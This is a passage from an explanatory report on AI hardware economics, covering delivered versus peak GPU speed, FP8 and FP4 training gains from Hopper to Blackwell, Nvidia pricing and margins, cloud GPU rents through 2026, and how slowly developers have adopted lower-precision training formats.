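Utilization also changes as software improves. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, tracked the training speed of a 175-billion-weight model on 128 H100s during 2024. Utilization rose from 34% to 54% in BF16 and from 29.5% to 39.5% in FP8. Software alone raised delivered speed by 57% in BF16 and 34% in FP8, about as much as a year of growth in hardware price-performance. Someone comparing an old chip on its early software with a new chip on current software would wrongly attribute this gain to the new chip.

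Such gains can't continue at that pace for long, because utilization can't exceed 100%. Between November 2024 and April 2025, training a smaller model on H100s became only slightly faster.

### Llama 3 and Llama 4

Judging by two Meta models, FP8 may bring no benefit in practice. Meta trained Llama 3 405B in BF16 on about 16,000 H100s. Patel and Nishball put utilization at 41%, or about 400 TFLOP/s per GPU. Meta reportedly trained a later model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in FP8 on about 32,000 GPUs, at 390 TFLOP/s each. If those were also H100s, peak speed doubled but delivered speed did not rise, so utilization fell to 20%.

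But the two models have different architectures. Llama 3 405B uses all its weights for every token. Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its weights among separate subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This reduces the arithmetic per token, but it also applies each expert's weights to fewer tokens and requires GPUs to send tokens to one another.

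Delivered speed varied widely between models in NVIDIA's H100 benchmarks. In FP8, Llama 3.1 405B ran at 784 TFLOP/s per GPU, while two mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, ran at only about 340 and 240. Behemoth's 390 would be a good result compared with those two.

Cluster size also affects utilization, because more GPUs have to exchange results and wait for one another. In Patel and Nishball's tests, a 70-billion-weight model's utilization in FP8 fell from 38.1% on 64 GPUs to 35.5% on 2,048. With Llama 3 405B, utilization hardly fell between 576 and 2,304 GPUs. Their 54% in BF16 was well above Meta's 41% on 16,000 GPUs, though newer software may explain some of that difference.

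Measuring FP8's speedup over BF16 requires training the same model on the same GPUs in both formats. On 2,304 H100s, Llama 3 405B reached 54% utilization in BF16, or roughly 535 TFLOP/s per GPU, and about 43% in FP8, or roughly 850 TFLOP/s. FP8 was therefore about 1.6 times as fast. Patel and Nishball estimate that training the full model in BF16 would cost $29.1 million, so an FP8 run would cost about $18 million if it needed no extra tokens to reach the same quality.

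FP8 helped less with the 70-billion-weight model, which trained 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16. The speedup also shrank as BF16 software improved, falling from 1.7 times to 1.5 times on the 175-billion-weight model during 2024.

### From Hopper to Blackwell in training

The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. The GB300 uses Blackwell Ultra, a later version of Blackwell. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* puts the GB200's peak speed at 2,500 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, 2.5 times the H100's. The GB200 peaks at about 5,000 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 10,000 in FP4.

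MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality. This is a better test than operations per second, because a fast run fails if the model doesn't reach that quality. Nvidia submits and tunes its own entries, but MLCommons verifies the results. In the June 2025 round, Nvidia reported that 512 Hopper GPUs took 269 minutes on the Llama 3.1 405B test and 512 Blackwell GPUs took 121 minutes, which is 2.2 times as fast.

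In the next round, Nvidia used FP4 for the first time, and Blackwell's advantage over Hopper rose to 3 times at equal numbers of GPUs. Nvidia later reported up to 3.2 times. Each Blackwell GPU did 42% more work than in the previous round, which Nvidia attributes to FP4 and better software. In Nvidia's other benchmarks, the GB200 trained this model 1.33 times as fast in NVFP4 as in FP8 with the same software release, which would leave roughly 7% for software.

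A faster network can raise delivered speed without changing the chip's arithmetic. The GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between chips, while the usual B200 server connects 8. Nvidia tested both on DeepSeek-V3 with 256 GPUs, and each GB200 delivered 1,046 TFLOP/s, 1.44 times as much as a B200. The GB200's peak is only 11% higher, so the network probably accounts for most of the difference. On a small model that needs 8 GPUs, the B200 was as fast as the GB200.

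The GB300 has the same FP8 peak as the GB200 but trained Llama 3.1 405B about 1.25 times as fast in that format. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1*, a cloud company's account of its own results, reports a similar advantage of 27%. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a speedup of up to 1.6 times for the June 2026 round, but that comparison draws on results from several rounds and may include newer software. NVIDIA attributes the speedup to the GB300's larger memory and higher power limit. With more memory, each GPU can hold more of the model and spend less time waiting for other GPUs.

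Software made a similar difference in much less time. In three months of 2026, the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s.

The table shows how much of each increase in peak speed reached the user. The last column gives the gain per doubling of peak speed, so 2.0 means users received the full increase.

| Change | Model trained | Gain in peak speed | Delivered gain | Delivered per doubling |
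|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 in FP32 → V100 with tensor cores | ResNet-50 | 11.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| BF16 → FP8 on H100 | Llama 3 405B | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| BF16 → FP8 on H100, 2,048 GPUs | Llama 3 70B | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| BF16 → FP8 on GB200 | DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| FP8 → FP4 on GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| H100 → GB200, both in FP8 (Nvidia's tests) | Llama 3.1 405B | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
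| H100 → GB200, both in FP8 (MLPerf) | Llama 3.1 405B | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| H100 in FP8 → GB200 in FP4 (MLPerf) | Llama 3.1 405B | 5.1 | 3.0–3.2 | 1.6 |

When a new chip ran the same format, actual speed rose nearly as much as peak speed, because Nvidia also increased the chip's bandwidth and improved its network. Changing only the format delivered much less of the peak gain, because it speeds up only part of the work, as the first tensor cores did. Going from 16 bits to 4 quadruples peak speed on a GB200, but by these measurements it would make training only about 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast. Huang counts this change as a factor of four in his 1,000-fold figure.

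The gain per dollar is smaller still, because a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, by Patel and Nishball's estimate. A 2.2-fold speed-up in FP8 therefore gives 1.4 times as much training per dollar, and the FP4 results give 1.9 to 2.0 times as much. A trend of 30% a year would have given 1.6 times as much, so the GB200 was slightly behind that trend in FP8 and less than a year ahead of it in FP4.

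These benchmarks also leave out breakdowns. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that no company had yet completed a large training run on the GB200 NVL72, because its software was immature and its internal connections often failed.

### From Hopper to Blackwell in inference

The reported gains in inference are far larger. SemiAnalysis launched its open benchmark in October 2025. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) described in the announcement, *InferenceMAX*, how new hardware brings step jumps every year while software improves continuously. By February 2026, Patel and colleagues were testing nearly 1,000 GPUs. Nvidia and AMD provided machines and helped tune them, but SemiAnalysis publishes the code so others can repeat the tests.

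On DeepSeek-R1, a large mixture-of-experts model, a GB300 in FP4 produced up to 100 times as many tokens as an H100 in FP8. With both chips in FP8, the GB300 produced up to 65 times as many. Yet the GB300's peak speed in FP4 is only about 7.6 times the H100's in FP8, and its bandwidth is 2.4 times the H100's.

The largest ratio comes from a test in which each user receives 116 tokens per second. An H100 can probably reach that speed only by serving very few users at once, so its total output falls sharply. The response-time limit in Google's test of its first TPU had a similar but smaller effect. Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100 at 40 tokens per second per user. Because a Blackwell GPU costs more, this implies about 15 times as many tokens per GPU.

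That 15-fold gain can be roughly divided into three parts:

- **Format.** The step from 65 to 100 times suggests that FP4 contributes a factor of about 1.5.
- **Network.** At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in a GB200 NVL72 produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an 8-GPU server.
- **Chip and remaining software.** The other two factors leave about 3.3, a little more than the growth in bandwidth.

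These factors come from tests at different speeds, so the division is only approximate. The network's contribution depends especially on the speed each user receives. When many GPUs share one copy of the model, each weight they read can serve more users, which raises FLOP per byte, but the GPUs have to exchange tokens constantly. NVLink carries 900 GB/s from each GPU, while the usual connections between servers carry 50 to 100 GB/s. At 130 tokens per second per user, when each GPU served few users, the larger network had almost no advantage and made each token more expensive.

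Software can matter as much as a new generation of chips. In about four months, software updates doubled the B200's output at some speeds, while the older H200's output stayed the same in one well-tuned configuration. Multi-token prediction has the model predict several tokens and then check them together, so reading the weights once can produce more than one token. In one test, it cut the cost per million tokens from 25 cents to 6.

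AMD's MI355X competed well with Nvidia's B200 in FP8 when both used the same open-source software. It fell well behind when operators combined FP4 with methods for spreading the work over many GPUs, even though SemiAnalysis' models of the hardware predicted a gain from that combination.

Peak speed also poorly predicted the difference between Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra. Blackwell Ultra is specified to be 1.5 times as fast in FP4, with no advantage in FP8 or bandwidth. Patel and colleagues found it was only 1.1 times as fast in FP4 but up to 1.5 times as fast in FP8. They suspect that the software was not yet ready for the new chip.

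MLPerf's inference results again suggest that requiring fast responses lowers throughput. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reports that 288 Blackwell Ultra GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 produced 2.49 million tokens per second when they could process requests in any order. When requests arrived as they would from users, with limits on the waiting time, the same GPUs produced 1.56 million, or 38% fewer.

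## Chip prices, vendor margins and cloud rents

A faster chip improves compute per dollar only if its price rises proportionally less than its speed. Nvidia makes over 90% of data-center GPU sales, according to figures that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite. With so few rivals, it can charge buyers much of what a new chip is worth to them.

Suppose an old chip costs $10,000 and a new one does three times as much work. The new chip is worth up to about $30,000 to a buyer, because three old ones would do the same work. It is worth somewhat more if it also saves on servers and power. A seller with no rivals can charge almost $30,000, even if the chip costs $5,000 to make, and the buyer gets hardly any more compute per dollar than before. If several companies sell equally good chips, each can win customers by charging less, which pushes the price towards $5,000.

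The most a seller can charge also depends on demand. If a shortage doubles the price of the old chip, a seller can charge up to $60,000 for the new one, even though neither chip has changed.

A ratio of logarithms gives the share of a speed-up that a higher price absorbs:

share absorbed = ln(new price / old price) / ln(new speed / old speed)

At 0%, the buyer gets the whole speed-up, and at 100%, compute per dollar stays the same. The table applies this to peak 16-bit speed.

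| Comparison | Gain in speed | Rise in price | Gain per dollar | Share absorbed by price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 server → V100 server, 2017 | 5.9 times | 1.16 times | 5.1 times | 8% |
| A100 → H100, as sellers pitched it | 3 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 63% |
| H100 → B200, middle of quoted prices | 2.3 times | 1.08 times | 2.1 times | 9% |
| All Nvidia data-center GPUs, per year | 62% | 14.8% | 41% | 28% |
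| Fastest Nvidia GPU of each year, per year | 69% | 22.7% | 37% | 39% |

The second row comes from Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, which reports that sellers told investors the H100 was three times as powerful as the A100 at twice the price. Nvidia's first tensor cores had given buyers a far larger gain in performance per dollar.

### Launch prices

The last two rows come from Del Sozzo and colleagues' data for 2007 to 2025. Over those 18 years, a launch price growing 14.8% a year rises 12-fold, and one growing 22.7% a year rises 40-fold. In 2025, the B300 cost almost five times as much as the best server and workstation CPUs from Intel and AMD.

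Price increases offset a larger share of the speed gains for the fastest GPUs than for GPUs overall. Value pricing would produce this pattern, because buyers who want the fastest chip have the fewest alternatives. But some of the price increase paid for more hardware. The fastest chips gained a lot of silicon and memory, and their rated power rose from 171 watts to 1,100. General inflation also explains a little of the increase.

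These launch prices are weak data. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected them from hardware databases and other websites and found accurate prices especially hard to get. Nvidia often sells its newest chips only as parts of larger systems, so those chips have no separate price.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000* traces the usual price quoted for Blackwell to a television interview in which Huang gave a range of $30,000 to $40,000. He later said the price would vary because Nvidia did not plan to sell just the chip. TechRadar reports analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000 for the H100 at peak demand.

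Given these price ranges, the B200 could have cost between 25% less and 60% more than the H100, which would make its 16-bit speed per dollar 1.4 to 3.0 times as high. At a trend of 33% a year, going from 1.4 to 3.0 would take 2.7 years, so we can't tell from launch prices whether Blackwell was ahead of the trend or behind it.

### Production cost and margins

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the cost of each part of the chip:

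| Part | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins the dies and the memory | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost when packaging fails | about $1,000 ($420 to $1,700) |
| Two logic dies | $900 |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing (the remainder) | about $500 |

The logic dies contain the tensor cores and the circuits for low-precision arithmetic, yet they account for less than 15% of the production cost and 2% to 3% of the selling price. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60% of the dies on it work. A wafer holds roughly 60 dies of this size, so two working dies cost about $940, close to Epoch AI's figure.

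The B200 sells for $30,000 to $40,000, about five to six times what it costs to make. Its gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is therefore 79% to 84%. These costs exclude research, software and networking. Nvidia's actual margin is probably lower, because it sells most Blackwell chips inside boards and servers whose other parts are less profitable.

The H100 seems to have had an even higher gross margin, which SemiAnalysis put above 85% in 2024. Raymond James, an investment firm quoted by TechRadar, estimated that the H100 cost $3,320 to produce and the B200 over $6,000. At the middle of the quoted price ranges, Nvidia would earn about $29,000 in gross profit on either chip. If so, its gross profit per unit of 16-bit speed fell by more than half from the H100 to the B200, and buyers at those prices got most of the benefit of the B200's extra speed.

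Company-wide margins are more reliable, since Nvidia has to report them. It reported 75.5% for its 2025 fiscal year, which ended in January 2025, and 71.3% for fiscal 2026. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, the margin was 74.8%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia moved from Hopper to Blackwell without a lasting rise in its margin, which suggests that its prices rose roughly in line with its costs.

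The margin still substantially reduces compute per dollar. At a 75% margin, the price is four times the production cost. If competition cut the margin to 50%, prices would halve and compute per dollar would double without a new chip. This one-time gain would equal about 2.4 years of progress at 33% a year.

Memory makers have begun to take a larger share. In August 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, described "extreme pricing conditions" in the memory market (NDTV Profit, *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'*, 2026). The company expected its margin to fall to 71% or 72% in the quarter after October, then recover slightly as its own price increases took effect. Huang said Nvidia had decided to "rip the band-aid off" (Moriarty, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*, 2026).

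In Epoch AI's breakdown, doubling the price of memory would add at least $2,900 to the cost of a B200, or about 8% of a $35,000 price. Nvidia could absorb that increase and remain very profitable, but it has passed on at least part of its higher costs. Dagens PS's *Nvidia varnar* (2026) mentions unconfirmed industry reports that server prices would rise by more than 15% for some large customers, after an earlier increase in July.

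### Rents from 2023 to 2026

Rents reflect changes in the cost of compute sooner than launch prices do, because rents change while a chip is in use. The H100 has gone through a shortage, a glut and a second shortage with no change to its hardware.

When the H100 reached the market in March 2023, demand from new AI companies pushed its rent to about $4.70 an hour, according to Latent Space. Cloud companies then bought so many that supply exceeded demand, and the rent fell to about $2 an hour. Rents for H100s and A100s fell again in the spring and summer of 2025 before steadying, according to a November 2025 edition of *Charts of the Week* from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

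Most people in the business expected Blackwell to push H100 rents lower still. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes how the opposite happened. The rent on a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to several causes:

- AI agents and tools that generate images and video greatly increased the demand for inference.
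- Memory became so expensive that server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new clusters as a result.
- AI laboratories renewed their contracts for old H100s, so few of those chips came back on the market.

By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. SemiAnalysis sells rental data and arranges some rental deals, so it has an interest in an active market, but other sources also show rents rising. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) cites figures from Silicon Data, a price-tracking company, that show the H100's rent rising from just under $2 at the start of the year to nearly $3 in August. The B200's rent rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.

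The table converts these rents into 16-bit operations at peak speed. The last two rows are list prices at Nebius, a cloud company.

| Date | Chip and type of rent | Dollars per hour | 16-bit FLOP per dollar, × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100, early market rate | 4.70 | 0.76 |
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | 1.70 | 2.1 |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | 2.35 | 1.5 |
| August 2026 | H100, Silicon Data | nearly 3 | 1.2 |
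| August 2026 | B200, Silicon Data | 5.50–5.80 | 1.4–1.5 |
| October 2026 | H100, on demand | 4.50 | 0.79 |
| October 2026 | B200, on demand | 8.50 | 0.95 |

Some of these differences come from contract terms, since a customer who commits to a year usually pays less than one who can leave at any hour. Even so, the H100's rent varied by a factor of up to 2.8, more than the 2.3-fold difference in 16-bit speed between the H100 and the B200. The rise in one-year contract prices alone cancelled out, in five months, the equivalent of 1.2 years of progress at 30% a year for renters.

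Price indexes agree on the direction for 2026 but not on the size of the rise. The most widely quoted figures come from a16z, which used data from Ornn, a company building a marketplace for compute. a16z has money in Ornn, as a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* announces. Two press accounts of a16z's figures differ:

| Rise in rent since January 2026 | Asianet Newsable | iXBT |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
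| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 65% | 73% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 | higher, no figure | 9% |

The iXBT column comes from *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site. Asianet Newsable also reports a range of 9% to 143%, but as how far rents exceed the level expected if each chip lost value evenly over six years. The iXBT article may therefore have mislabelled that measure as the rise since January, or the two accounts could cover different dates. Both report that even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more to rent than in January.

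The starting level is also uncertain. Tunguz, a venture investor who follows Ornn's index, reports that the B200's rent rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. iXBT says that B200 rents had at one point fallen about 23% below their January level. If $2.31 was that low point, the January rent was about $3, but Silicon Data puts it at nearly $5. Much of the doubling in Ornn's data may therefore reflect an unusually low starting price that other indexes do not show.

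Tunguz's figures also show how quickly rising rents can offset a speed-up. In early March, a B200 cost $0.28 more per hour than an H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. By late April, it cost $1.80 more, and the premium had risen from 14% to 57%. The B200 has 2.3 times the H200's peak 16-bit speed, so its speed per rental dollar fell from 2.0 times the H200's to about 1.4 times in under two months.

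### One example: Nebius in October 2026

Nebius raised its on-demand rates on October 1, 2026. Asianet Newsable (2026) took the new rates from a customer notice that users shared online. The last two columns divide each chip's peak speed by its new rent and compare the result with the H100's.

| Chip | Old rate per hour | New rate per hour | 16-bit operations per dollar | Operations per dollar in narrowest format |
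|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 1 | 1 |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

For the B200, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The rent is 8.50/4.50 = 1.89 times the H100's.
2. In 16-bit formats, the B200 performs 2,250/990 = 2.27 times as many operations per second. That gives 2.27/1.89 = 1.2 times as many per dollar.
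3. In its narrowest format, FP4, the B200 reaches 9,000 TFLOP/s, while the H100 reaches 1,980 in FP8. The ratio is 4.55, or 2.4 per dollar.

The B200's higher rent offsets 78% of its gain in 16-bit speed, so customers who train in 16 bits have little reason to switch. Those who can use FP4 get more than twice as many operations per dollar. The gain in delivered speed is smaller, as Blackwell's roughly threefold lead in the MLPerf training tests would shrink to about 1.6 to 1.7 times per dollar at these rents.

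Renters also pay for things other than arithmetic speed. The H200 costs 20% more to rent than the H100, although its peak speed is the same, and the B300 costs 12% more than the B200, although it is no faster at 16-bit arithmetic. Memory probably explains most of the H200's higher price.

Comparing two chips on the same day can hide progress in compute per dollar. If customers can choose either chip, the older chip's owner has to lower its rent until it offers similar value, so a ratio near one is normal in a working market. Progress normally appears as a falling rent for the older chip, but in 2026 that rent rose.

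Between the H100's early rent of $4.70 and Nebius's $8.50 for a B200 about three and a half years later, 16-bit operations per dollar rose by a factor of only 1.26, or 7% a year. Operations per dollar in each chip's narrowest format (FP8 for the H100, FP4 for the B200) rose by a factor of 2.5, or 30% a year. The step from FP8 to FP4 thus only returned the rental market to its usual rate of improvement. Silicon Data's lower B200 rents from August give about 20% a year for 16-bit operations and nearly 50% for the narrowest formats.

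### Rivals and large buyers

The strongest evidence that buyers kept much of the speed-up comes from inference. A later SemiAnalysis article argues that output per GPU has risen by more than chip prices, so the cost of producing a token has fallen sharply. AI companies' gross margin on inference rose from below 40% to above 70% within a few months, which means their production costs must have fallen from over 60 cents per dollar of revenue to under 30. The average price of a token also fell, so the cost per token more than halved. Better software and a larger share of reused input probably account for part of this, since few companies could replace their chips so quickly. Still, the higher margins show that AI companies, rather than Nvidia or the final customer, kept a large part of the savings.

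Competition should limit what Nvidia can charge. Google designs its own TPUs and Amazon its own Trainium chips, so neither pays Nvidia's margin on them. If a company could build a chip equal to the B200 for $6,400 and spent another $6,400 per chip on design, it would get about 2.7 times as much compute per dollar as a buyer who paid $35,000 for a B200. But a cloud company can rent out its own chips at the market price and keep the profit Nvidia would have made, rather than pass the saving on to customers.

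Rivals' chips also have to be good enough to draw customers away. SemiAnalysis judged in 2024 that Nvidia's B100 clearly beat AMD's MI300X, Intel's Gaudi 3 and the large cloud companies' own chips, except for Google's TPU. If that was right, Amazon's Trainium put little pressure on Nvidia's prices, though Amazon has since had time to improve it. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have narrowed the gap since then, but not enough to cause a major shift in the market.

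AMD's prices rose along with Nvidia's during the shortage. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which covers 52 cloud companies, shows that list rents for AMD's MI300X and Nvidia's B200 and B300 roughly doubled in the year to May 2026. Customers who could not get Nvidia chips apparently bid up the alternatives. Nvidia's margin of nearly 75% in October suggests that competition had not yet forced it to cut prices. The company expects the margin to fall and blames memory.

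Large buyers often pay less than list prices suggest. According to SemiAnalysis, most GPUs are on privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. The biggest contracts run four or five years and cover tens of thousands of GPUs. The largest cloud companies buy their chips outright and accounted for 56% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the October quarter. List prices also vary by provider, and Sarı finds that the largest clouds list the same GPU at three to six times the rate of the cheapest smaller ones.

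This weakens any estimate of the price level, including the Nebius example, more than it weakens the evidence for the trend. SemiAnalysis' H100 index, which tracks negotiated contracts, rose 38% in five months. SemiAnalysis also reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. If rental compute per dollar had grown 30% a year, the rent for an unchanged chip would have fallen by 41% to 54% over those two or three years. Customers with older fixed-price contracts avoid the increase until those contracts end.

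### Erased or delayed

Higher prices have reduced the long-run gains in compute per dollar but have not erased them. Since 2007, rising launch prices have offset between a quarter and two-fifths of the growth in Nvidia's peak 16-bit speed. Buyers are unlikely to recover all of those lost gains, because part of the price increase pays for bigger chips and more memory.

Shortages have mostly delayed gains in compute per dollar. In 2023, high rents offset much of the H100's speed-up for renters. By October 2025, its rent had fallen by about two-thirds, so renters received the gain roughly two and a half years after the chip arrived. A similar delay now seems to affect Blackwell, at least for 16-bit work.

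How long this delay lasts depends on supply. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, and each new chip adds capacity that could bring rents down. But Nvidia's commitments to suppliers reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier. Nvidia attributed most of the increase to multiyear agreements to buy memory, which suggests it does not expect the memory shortage to end soon.

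## The lag between hardware support and use in large training runs

Buyers get a new chip's gains late partly because prices are high, but also because developers have usually taken several years to switch to the lower-precision formats it supports. If a chip multiplies 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, a training run that still uses 16 bits doesn't benefit from the extra speed. Because developers switch at different times, a sudden gain in chip specifications can become a gradual gain in the average training run.

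### Epoch AI's adoption study

The main evidence on timing comes from Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), which starts from 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025. FP16 and BF16 each gained some users in their first two years, reached half of models around the third year and became the default within five. FP8 was still emerging in May 2025. Epoch AI expects it to become the standard by about 2028 if it follows the same pattern, and 4-bit training may come after that.

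Epoch AI's script searched each model's technical report and code for terms such as "fp16" and "mixed_precision" and kept the text around them. GPT-4.1, a language model, extracted evidence of the training format from these passages and combined it into one label per model. This identified the format for only 272 of the 837 models, about a third. Epoch AI compared the script's labels with 194 that its researchers had assigned by hand and found 8 errors, or 4%. A larger set of more than 1,500 models, 570 of them with a known format, showed very similar trends.

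The missing two-thirds are a bigger problem than the errors. Many developers of recent high-profile models publish little about how they trained them. Epoch AI notes that early adopters of a new format tend to be near the frontier, often around or above the 90th percentile in training compute for their year. If the developers who publish nothing resemble these early adopters, adoption happened earlier than Epoch AI's curve shows. The study also counts every model once, whether it took a day or three months to train, so a format's share of models may differ greatly from its share of compute.

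The length of the lag also depends on the chip used as the starting point. In May 2025, Epoch AI placed BF16 near the end of a four-year cycle, so that cycle began around 2021. Google's second TPU had supported BF16 since 2017, and Nvidia's A100 since 2020. BF16 therefore took about eight years to become the default after the first chip supported it, but only about five after an Nvidia GPU did.

### First chips, methods and models

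*Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) presented the first complete method for FP16 four months after the V100's release. Micikevicius and colleagues proposed their FP8 formats in September 2022, the month of the H100's release, but DeepSeek-V3, the best-known early example of a large model trained in FP8, appeared more than two years later. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a method for FP4 and reports a test on a model with 12 billion weights. NVIDIA then used the method for two much larger models, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

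| Format | First chips | Workable method | Large model | Time from chip to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | P100, April 2016; V100, June 2017 | October 2017 | Networks with over 100 million weights, October 2017 | 4 months from the V100 |
| BF16 | Google's second TPU, May 2017; A100, May 2020 | The FP16 method without loss scaling | Llama 3 405B, 2024 (a late example) | – |
| FP8 | H100, September 2022 | September 2022 | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights, December 2024 | 27 months |
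| FP4 | B200, March 2024 | September 2025 | Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion weights, March 2026 | 24 months |

Three months after Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia published Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia says this is the largest demonstration of stable 4-bit training that it knows of.

These dates are approximate. Developers start training months before they publish a model, so the real lags are shorter than those in the table. The date for the B200 is also when it was announced, not when buyers received it. Measured from late 2024, when Blackwell systems reached buyers, the lag for FP4 was closer to a year and a half.

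Micikevicius and colleagues had successfully tested FP8 on a model with 175 billion weights by 2022. Meta still trained Llama 3 405B in BF16, on H100s that could have run FP8. Smaller companies have since adopted FP8, including the translation company DeepL, which has 544 H100s. By September 2025, NVIDIA was calling FP8 training "widely adopted", four months after Epoch AI had called it emerging. It is hard to say which description was more accurate, because NVIDIA sells the chips and Epoch AI cannot observe training at closed laboratories.

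### Small gradients in FP16

Training changes each weight in small steps, which are usually the gradient multiplied by a small number called the learning rate. FP16 can lose these steps in two ways. Its smallest positive value is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 1 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero. FP16 values just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0003 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, even after a thousand such steps that should raise it to 1.3.

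The method of Narang and colleagues deals with both problems:

1. Keep a master copy of every weight in FP32, and make an FP16 copy of it for each training step.
2. Run the network in FP16, but add up the products in FP32. The result is the loss, a number that measures the network's error.
3. Multiply the loss by a constant, such as 1,024. Every gradient then grows by the same factor, so 1 × 10⁻⁸ becomes 1.024 × 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can represent.
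4. Calculate the gradients in FP16, convert them to FP32 and divide them by 1,024. The example comes back as 1.001 × 10⁻⁸.
5. Use the gradients to update the FP32 master copy. If any gradient has overflowed to infinity, skip the update.

Step 3 is called loss scaling. Networks differ in how much scaling they need. In a network for recognising Mandarin speech, about 5% of the weight gradients were too small for FP16, and updating the weights directly in FP16 reduced its accuracy by 80% in relative terms. An object-detection network failed to train without loss scaling, but a factor of 8 was enough. Six image classifiers needed no scaling. In a worked example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), 36% of a network's gradients still round to zero after scaling by 65,536.

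At first, developers often had to find a suitable scaling factor by trial and error. As *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) explains, software now adjusts the factor automatically, raising it after a number of steps without an overflow and lowering it as soon as one occurs. The common training frameworks include this feature, and developers can usually turn it on with a few lines of code. In 2017, by contrast, Narang and colleagues needed a modified version of the Caffe framework to use tensor cores.

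BF16 avoids loss scaling because it has the same range as FP32 and can hold a gradient of 1 × 10⁻⁸. But BF16 values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, eight times the spacing in FP16, so small weight updates are even more likely to be rounded away and an FP32 master copy of the weights remains useful. BF16 needed less new software than FP16, which suggests that it spread late mainly because Nvidia's GPUs did not support it until 2020.

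### Scales and running totals in FP8

One scaling factor for the whole network is no longer enough in FP8. According to *the state of fp8 training* (2025), the usual procedure is to multiply each array of 16-bit numbers by its own scale, round the results to FP8, multiply the matrices while adding up the products in FP32, and convert the output back, usually to 16 bits.

Even one scale per array can fail, because a large value can make small ones round to zero, as in a 4-bit block. Suppose the largest value in an array is 100 and a group elsewhere in it contains values around 0.0002. The software multiplies everything by 4.48 so that 100 becomes 448, the maximum in E4M3. The small values become about 0.0009, which is less than half of E4M3's smallest positive value of about 0.002, so they round to zero.

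Fine-grained scaling gives each small group of values its own scale, so a large value elsewhere in the array no longer affects the group's scale. If the largest value in the group is 0.0003, the software can multiply the group by about 1.5 million. Then 0.0002 becomes about 299, which rounds to 288. Scaling it back down gives 0.000193, an error of about 4%.

As in FP16, long sums in FP8 would lose their small terms unless the totals were kept in a wider format. DeepSeek-V3's developers used a wider format for the totals and gave each small block of values its own scaling factor.

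Developers also have to decide which parts of a network can use FP8. The notes *low precision training*, which draw on a talk at Nvidia's 2025 conference, describe dividing the network into regions that tolerate FP8 and regions that need 16 bits or more, then watching the run closely for signs of damage. This takes engineering time as well as a suitable chip, and the right division may differ for each new network design.

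### Random rounding in FP4

Training in FP4 takes more than the block scales already included in the 4-bit formats. NVIDIA adds four techniques, and removing any one of them made its 12-billion-parameter model train less well.

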